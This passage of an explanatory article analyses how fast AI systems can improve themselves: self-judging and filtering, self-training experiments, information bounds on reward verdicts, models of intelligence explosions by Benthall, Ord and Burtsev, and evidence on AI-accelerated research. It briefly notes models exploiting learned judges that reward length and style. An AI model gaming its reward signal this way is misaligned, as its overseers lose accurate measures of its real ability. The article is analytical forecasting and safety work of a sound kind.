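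They model the data as a Gaussian and the filter as a rule that keeps the fixed fraction of samples closest to a target. The model's mean moves to the target, and its variance shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of generations. In the simplest case, the target is already at the centre of the data and the batches are large. If $v$ is the variance of the selected samples relative to the unselected ones, generation $t$ multiplies the total variance by about

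$$1 - \frac{1-v}{t+1}$$

Keeping the closest half gives $v = 0.14$, which leaves about 2% of the original variance after 100 generations. Discarding only the most distant tenth gives $v = 0.62$ and leaves about 20%. Without selection, accumulation would preserve almost all of the original variance.

A stricter filter therefore makes each batch look better by the local standard but removes variety faster. Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data, and report that this reduced the loss of variety in their experiments. Their theorems assume that the filter favours a single target. That assumption doesn't fit a proof checker, which accepts any valid proof. It is closer to a judge that prefers solutions resembling a model answer.

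### Self-judging on logic puzzles

In practice, the improvement lost to an imperfect judge depends on how far the model would have gotten by training with perfect verdicts. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on puzzles in which the model has to work out from characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

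The experiments used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and each model was given puzzles without solutions. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer repeatedly. An answer counted as right or wrong only if a large enough share of the verdicts on it agreed. Training then raised the probability of answers judged right relative to answers judged wrong. In a second version, the model revised a rejected answer until it accepted the result. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved up to eight.

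| Parameters | Before training | Judging its own answers, best setting | Judging and revising | Perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The researchers tried four levels of agreement for judging, and three of them lowered the smallest model's accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. Revision did not help that model either, because it often turned right answers into wrong ones. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was not trained and served only as a reference.

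Qi and colleagues conclude that self-judging needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles. The filtering arithmetic gives a reason to expect some such threshold, but we can't tell from their comparison where it is, because no model started between 7.8% and 31%. Qi and colleagues also cite other methods that improved models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

The 12-billion-parameter model appears to judge its own outputs almost perfectly, but even perfect verdicts added only 6.1 points in the same setting. A harder task with more room for improvement would test this better.

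The 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third, reaching 44.1%. When the second round instead used harder puzzles, with four or five people, the model reached 44.8% by judging its own answers in both rounds and 53.3% with perfect verdicts in both. It also reached 53.3% when it judged itself on the easy puzzles and received perfect verdicts on the harder ones, but only 48.0% when the order was reversed. So the model's own verdicts were good enough for puzzles it could mostly solve, but correct verdicts mattered for those it usually failed.

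The gains were smaller in mathematics. After training on 20,000 open-ended problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on a set of competition problems and 2.9 on problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model could not tell plausible but flawed arguments from sound ones, but they could not rule out that the training problems were too different from the tests. Self-judging barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle within 32 attempts, which fits the theory of sharpening.

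### Learning to add longer numbers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from self-generated data. They trained a small network (14 million parameters) on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and trained on its own unfiltered answers together with all the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

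This worked because the numbers were written backwards, starting with the units, so each step needed only a few digits and the network was nearly always right on slightly longer sums. With numbers in the usual order, a network that started at ten digits collapsed within ten rounds. Its wrong answers were often too short, so discarding answers clearly shorter than the longest in the batch was enough to keep accuracy above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

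Multiplication needed a better filter. Single networks were right 31% of the time when extending from five-digit numbers to products of five-digit and six-digit numbers. The researchers trained five networks separately and kept the answers on which at least four agreed, and 93.3% of those were right. By the odds formula, agreement worked like a judge that is about 31 times more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Agreement and the length rule together extended the networks' range to nine-digit numbers by the 31st round.

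The most direct evidence that self-generated data can harm a learner comes from ten networks that had learned to add numbers of up to ten digits. Each network generated between 10,000 and a million answers to 11-digit sums and trained on them. Larger sets lowered accuracy on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums for networks that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, but made no clear difference for those that started above it.

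All the runs used the same number of 11-digit training examples in total, with the smaller sets repeated more often. The share of wrong examples was therefore about the same, but their variety differed. At 97% accuracy, 10,000 answers contain about 300 different mistakes, while a million contain about 30,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that the greater variety biases the network more.

They also added artificial mistakes to the training data. Realistic mistakes, such as a dropped digit or an off-by-one digit, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This agrees with the earlier point that systematic errors matter more than noise. Networks became more tolerant of errors in later rounds but did not correct old ones. Their accuracy on sums they had once answered wrongly fell further as training continued.

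In some tasks, each round also extended the range by more than the last. The researchers cut the number of rounds needed to reach ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19 by taking larger steps when the network was ready for them. But they chose the size of each step by checking accuracy against the true answers, so the faster schedule depended on outside information.

The tasks were unusually favourable. The researchers knew exactly how difficult each problem was and could raise the difficulty one digit at a time. The right answers to short problems also already determined the method for long ones. The weekly loop would need a similar way to order its mathematics questions by difficulty, and a new kind of problem may have no slightly easier version.

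### How the judges compare

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank judges from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (a model's assessment of itself), and observe that the strength of reported self-improvement follows the same order. Repeated mistakes do more damage than random ones, so it helps to identify which mistakes each judge repeats.

- A proof checker accepts almost no invalid proofs. It can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, if whoever wrote the formal version did not capture the intended meaning. It also applies only to problems that someone has formalised.
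- Tests miss errors on inputs they do not cover. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time. If the tests stay the same, it will pass them in every round. With new random tests each time, it has less than a 1% chance of passing five rounds.
- A learned judge can judge open-ended work, but it may reward length and style, like the one that Li and colleagues trained on Gemini and MiMo answers. A model that trains against it for long enough will produce more of whatever it rewards.
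- A model that judges itself tends to share the mistakes it is supposed to find. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the score that every model gave its own answers most often was 10 out of 10.

Self-assessment may also improve the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised drafts of literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Chen and colleagues add that almost all the new systems in their survey base their self-criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or looking up a source.

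The ranking is a reasonable guide, but it does not prove that better judges cause the better results. Tasks with exact checkers, such as mathematics and code, may be easier to improve on for other reasons. Lee and colleagues compared judges on the same task, finding the shortest path through a maze. Agreement among three networks worked about as well as an exact check of the path. Checking only that the path ended in the right place worked much worse than checking every move.

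Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic test can accept every update that improves a program and reject every update that doesn't. More data can't remove this limit. For any such test, someone could write an update that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Such a test is possible if it only has to measure performance within a fixed time limit and choose from a finite list of updates. But they also construct a series of updates that each raise this time-limited score while lowering the true one. Their example doesn't show how often this happens.

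## Turn the bounds into a forecast of speed

To forecast how fast a model will improve, we need to know not only the limit on its learning but also how far it is from that limit, how much information each cycle provides, and how long a cycle takes.

### Benthall's argument from the limits of prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a system cannot do much to improve its predictions by modifying itself. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned in 2014 of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in a machine's intelligence. Bostrom's model is

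$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. If the system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that $R$ may rise too, because a system will probably use up the easy improvements first. If $R$ rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear.

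He then considers prediction, which he takes to be part of intelligence in any domain. A learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with a prior and updates it with data, so it can improve in four ways:

- It can compute the update more accurately, but no better than exactly.
- It can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could use a better prior. Benthall thinks it has no intelligent way to find one, because the prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data.
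- It can get better data. This has no fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world to collect them, so the difficulty depends on its surroundings.

Benthall concludes that changes to the algorithm alone are too limited to cause an explosion, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware. Zenil later reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument against the singularity.

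Critics replied that we can know a limit exists without knowing how far away it is. If the limits on accuracy and speed are far above human ability, a system could become dangerous long before it reached them. To rule that out, Benthall would have to show that $R$ rises steeply between the level of present systems and the level at which a system becomes dangerous, and he offers no measurements. Even a modest rise in $R$ prevents exponential growth, though growth can still be fast. For example, if $R$ rises as the square root of $I$, intelligence grows as the square of time. The paper is subtitled as a refutation of Bostrom, but Benthall writes that the argument is not decisive.

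The points about data and priors are also weaker than they look. A system with access to the internet might take years to process the data already there, so the need to collect more would not slow it at first. Real learners only approximate Bayes' rule, with limited memory and time, and much of their skill comes from approximating it well. A neural network's prior is in effect its architecture and training method, which researchers improve by experiment. Those improvements depend on data, but often on data that earlier systems already had and used badly.

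Only the point about missing facts still holds. A system cannot work out what its data do not determine, however well it computes, as the data-processing inequality also implies.

### How far learners are from the limits

For simple problems, the distance can be zero. When estimating a coin's probability of heads, the share of flips that land heads reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, so no unbiased estimator could have lower variance with the same number of flips. Language models seem to be much further from their limits.

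People show that a learner can become fluent with a small fraction of the text that present models use. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day has taken in about 220 million words, or some 285 million tokens, by the age of 20. Meta trained one of its Llama models on 15 trillion tokens, more than 50,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the person also learns by seeing, touching and acting, and evolution has given her brain a structure that works like a prior. The model also learns about far more subjects than she does. So we can't conclude that a better algorithm would need 50,000 times less text.

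Comparisons on identical data are cleaner. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, a newer type of network gained over 600 Elo points from the same games. In one of the TinyStories runs, three passes over the same stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 1.99. The weaker learners had therefore learned much less than their data allowed.

The computation needed has also fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Benthall's limit on speed therefore left plenty of room for improvement over those seven years, though companies also hired many more researchers and bought much more computing power to achieve these gains.

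A forecaster can measure how quickly models are improving now but cannot calculate how much further they can improve or when they will stop. The lower bounds in earlier sections apply to specified classes of models, such as frequency tables or regressions with $d$ weights, and nobody has a comparable bound for natural language.

### From samples to time

If a cycle of length $T$ brings $N$ verdicts that carry at most $b$ bits each, information arrives at a rate of at most

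$$\frac{N\,b}{T}$$

A developer can rarely change one of these quantities alone. If computing power limits the number of attempts, retraining every day instead of every week also divides the attempts per cycle by seven, so the rate stays the same.

A shorter cycle still helps, because an improved model makes the next attempts. Suppose a week's attempts improve some measure of ability by 10%, and each cycle's gain builds on the last. After a year, the measure is 142 times its starting value with weekly retraining, and about 73 times with monthly retraining that gains 43% each time. Retraining more than four times as often roughly doubles the result. Both figures assume a constant percentage gain, but under the data-flow formula the gain shrinks as the stock of data grows.

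The slowest stage limits how short a cycle can get. If a one-week cycle takes two days to write and check solutions, three to train and two to test the new model, writing and checking ten times faster only shortens it to 5.2 days. Some stages also have to wait for feedback from the outside world. Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours because users react to the model's edits within that time, whereas a model that proposes drugs would have to wait for trials.

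### Why a minimum cycle time matters

Many economic models of self-improvement use the equation $\dot A = kA^r$, where $A$ measures the system's ability or efficiency and $\dot A$ is its rate of change. If $r$ is greater than 1, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a limit for that date. If capability $I$ grows at a rate of at least $aI^p$ with $p > 1$, it becomes infinite no later than

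$$\frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a\,(p-1)}$$

If $dI/dt = aI^p$, with $I(0) = 1$, $a = 0.5$ per year and $p = 2$, then $I$ becomes infinite after two years. Estimating $p$ from records of past progress has been proposed as a test for runaway growth.

Toby Ord objects that such equations treat the feedback as instantaneous. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces them with separate cycles:

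$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

After any finite number of cycles, $A$ is finite, however large each step is, so it can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before then. Let $T_n$ be the generation time, the time the $n$th cycle takes. Ord proves that $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the sum of all the $T_n$ is finite and the gains $A_{n+1} - A_n$ add up to infinity.

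He illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In it, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. If the cycles shortened only as $1/n$, their total length would be unlimited, and speed would stay finite at every date, however large the gain per cycle.

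Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time each cycle of improvement can take, and even a short minimum changes the result a lot. Suppose the first cycle takes 26 weeks, each later cycle takes 20% less time than the one before, and each improves the system by 10%. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles fit into 130 weeks. If no cycle can take less than one week, the system completes 19 cycles in that time and becomes about six times better. After that it improves by 10% a week, which is still extremely fast.

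Ord's examples of real cycles run from decades, for a successor to the most advanced chip-making process, through months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. The course he considers most plausible begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the cycles, settles into a faster exponential, and levels off. He does not find the levelling off reassuring, since a tenfold speed-up alone would fit a decade of ordinary progress into a year.

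He lists training data among the possible ceilings. The data an AI system has, or could acquire during an explosion, may lack information about many domains, especially knowledge that people do not put into words. The information bounds would apply here, even to a system with ample computing power.

Ord's analysis also weakens the test that Jafari and colleagues propose. A slope measured over a few years cannot show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on all future growth. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would show acceleration, but ability would remain finite at every date if the pattern continued. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

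Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related limit by asking what happens to one small improvement in an AI system that helps with research. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

$$\mathcal R = \frac{\chi\, a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much the improvement could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if $\mathcal R$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

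However much computing power the developer adds, the extra gain can grow at a rate of at most $\ln \mathcal R/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the delay before an improvement shows up in a successor. With $\mathcal R = 1.5$ and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double. Halving the delay halves this minimum doubling time.

Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More staff and computing power can speed up research while the reproduction number $\mathcal R$ stays below 1. Measuring $\mathcal R$ within one company may also miss amplification across companies. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other company, which copies it. Neither company would amplify its gains alone, but together they have an $\mathcal R$ of 1.2.

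### What more reinforcement learning brings

In another analysis, Ord compared using more computation for reinforcement learning with using more for inference, which means letting the finished model write more before it answers. He estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains where this comes from in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model, which plot accuracy on the AIME competition against computation. A hundredfold increase in inference computation raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning computation raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so the same rise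 would take about a 10,000-fold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

The factor depends on how we measure the rise. In odds, inference brought a 16-fold improvement and reinforcement learning a fourfold one, which gives Ord's factor of 10,000. The same readings give about 4,300 if we measure the rise in percentage points. Ord also checked his estimate against later OpenAI models and found them broadly consistent with it.

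Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, that often seems the cheaper choice. It doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis and the charts contain few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computation as the one it replaced. If the same were true of o1, reinforcement learning would be about as effective as inference. Training also lets a model solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

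Epoch AI also disputes that the cost of inference will remain a burden. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

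The shape of the curve matters more to a forecast than the exact factor. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computation. If reinforcement learning keeps following a straight line on these charts, each equal gain will take a fixed multiple of all the computation the developer has used so far.

### A forecast for 100 million attempts a month

Suppose a company runs 100 million checked attempts a month, with a perfect judge and a pass rate of 20%. Each verdict carries at most $H(0.2) = 0.72$ bits, so a month's verdicts carry at most 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. If the judge were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the limit would fall to about 49 million bits. With a perfect judge, it would fall to about the same level if the company already knew which half of the problems the model always failed, and the model passed 40% of the time on the rest.

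At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, 72 million bits is the information in 24 million tokens of text. A pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens provides over 600,000 times as much. If each token provided only 0.01 learnable bits, as in the earlier example, the run would still provide about 2,000 times as much.

At 500 attempts per fact, as in the earlier example, the company could teach only about 200,000 unrelated facts in a month through verdicts. All of them would fit in a few million tokens of text.

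But the comparison does not limit how much a score can rise. Morris and colleagues got a clear gain in mathematics from 208 bits, and the monthly limit is almost 350,000 times larger. This company would also make as many attempts in less than two days as R1-Zero made in its entire training. If the model mainly needs to choose better among skills it already has, progress could be very fast.

To forecast progress from its supply of attempts, the company needs a trial run. Suppose the model passes 20% of a fixed test after a million attempts in that trial. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in attempts doubles the odds of a right answer, which is the slope Ord read from the o1 chart, applied here to attempts instead of computation. The company keeps the pass rate on the training problems at 20% by adding harder ones. In the third column of the table, the monthly supply grows 3.3-fold a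 year, the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's stock of AI chips.

| Total attempts | Time at a constant supply | Time at a growing supply | Pass rate on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 hours | 7 hours | 20% |
| 100 million | 1 month | 1 month | 50% |
| 1 billion | 10 months | 7 months | 67% |
| 10 billion | 8 years | 2 years | 80% |

The first month adds 30 percentage points and the next nine add 17. Extrapolating the first month in a straight line would predict a perfect score before the end of the third. The forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed slope. If the odds quadrupled with each tenfold increase, the pass rate would be 80% after a month and 94% after ten. The trial run should therefore cover at least two tenfold increases.

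### AI that does AI research

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed learning algorithm. An AI system that does AI research can change the algorithm, and claims about rapid self-improvement often confuse these two cases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is about the second case. It describes how staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went from writing all their own code to using chatbots for short pieces and then agents that write whole files. Anthropic is concerned that AI could eventually build its own successors.

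In the earlier formula, $\text{error} = C\,n^{-a}$, training on checked output increases $n$, the amount of useful data, while research can lower $C$ or raise $a$. With an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28, for example, halving the loss that more data can remove takes a little over half as much data. A single discovery of that kind would benefit every later model.

Experiments also bring in outside information, because they measure how well a new design predicts real text or solves real tasks. The main limits on progress are therefore how many experiments a company can afford, how long they take, and how many good ideas remain, rather than the number of bits per result.

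### Is AI research accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for progress in AI to accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They take both to have tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.
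- The response of ability to efficiency is about 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold increase. They infer this from the effect of computing power and assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
- The response of research to ability is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.

The last number must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. They estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, so the estimate is $(\ln 4)/16$, or about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, even though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

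This is weaker evidence against self-sustaining acceleration than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%. The evidence would be stronger if Claude had only doubled productivity, because the response would then be about 4%. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

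Other evidence shows rising use of AI in research more clearly than faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure what goes into research, and a company could spend that much either because the tools are very productive or because it expects them to be.

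Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring output. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, a recent Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and a company has reasons to present its own tools favourably.

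Anthropic's own safety assessment, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is more cautious. Anthropic states that the model is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and judges that the model does not meet the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

In a direct test by METR, AI models made little progress on their own in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the contest had reached a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps, and that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1%. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. It estimates that people would have gained about 4% for the same money, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

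Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low branches. Such an agent brings a burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out. Bottlenecks can have the same effect. If two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls only by a factor of 1.8. Making that part free would only halve the total cost.

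Computing power may be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for large training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some discoveries may help only when companies can afford larger runs. AI might also improve rapidly at writing and optimising code, where tests are quick, but less at work that is slow to check. If it did become useful more broadly, its revenue could pay for more chips and data, a feedback loop that the 15% threshold leaves out.

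The most informative experiment would be to give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, with equal staff and computing power, and compare how much they improve algorithms. Until companies publish results from an experiment like this, the evidence supports a forecast of faster research, but not of self-sustaining acceleration.

### Claims, bounds and tests

| Claim | What the theory implies | What to measure |
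|---|---|---|
| "It learns new facts from its own writing." | A closed loop cannot gain information about the world. | Accuracy on facts missing from the original data, with all outside inputs removed |
| "Training on its own output will ruin it." | The answer depends on whether old data stay in the training set. For regular models under accumulation, the error variance stays below 1.65 times that of the first fit. | Loss on real text, including rare subjects, with old data kept and with old data discarded |
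| "It gets a million new examples every week." | Only the effective sample size counts, relative to what the model has already learned. | The real share of the data, and the loss at several sizes of training set |
| "Rewards will teach it anything it lacks." | A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most $H(p)$ bits, and none if the result is certain. | Pass rates on individual problems, and scores on subjects without rewards |
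| "It can check its own work." | Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$, and repeated mistakes get through every round. | The shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, measured again after each round |
| "Its score rose 30 points in a month, so it will soon be perfect." | If returns are logarithmic, each equal gain takes a multiple of all earlier attempts. | The score over at least two tenfold increases in attempts |
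| "Its intelligence will become infinite by a certain date." | Generation times would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. | The length of every stage in a cycle, and the shortest time each could take |
| "Self-improvement cannot go far, because learning has limits." | A limit does not show how much room is left. | The data and computation needed to reach a fixed loss, year by year |
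| "AI research now accelerates by itself." | On current estimates, each index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. | Research progress with older and newer models, at equal staff and computing power |
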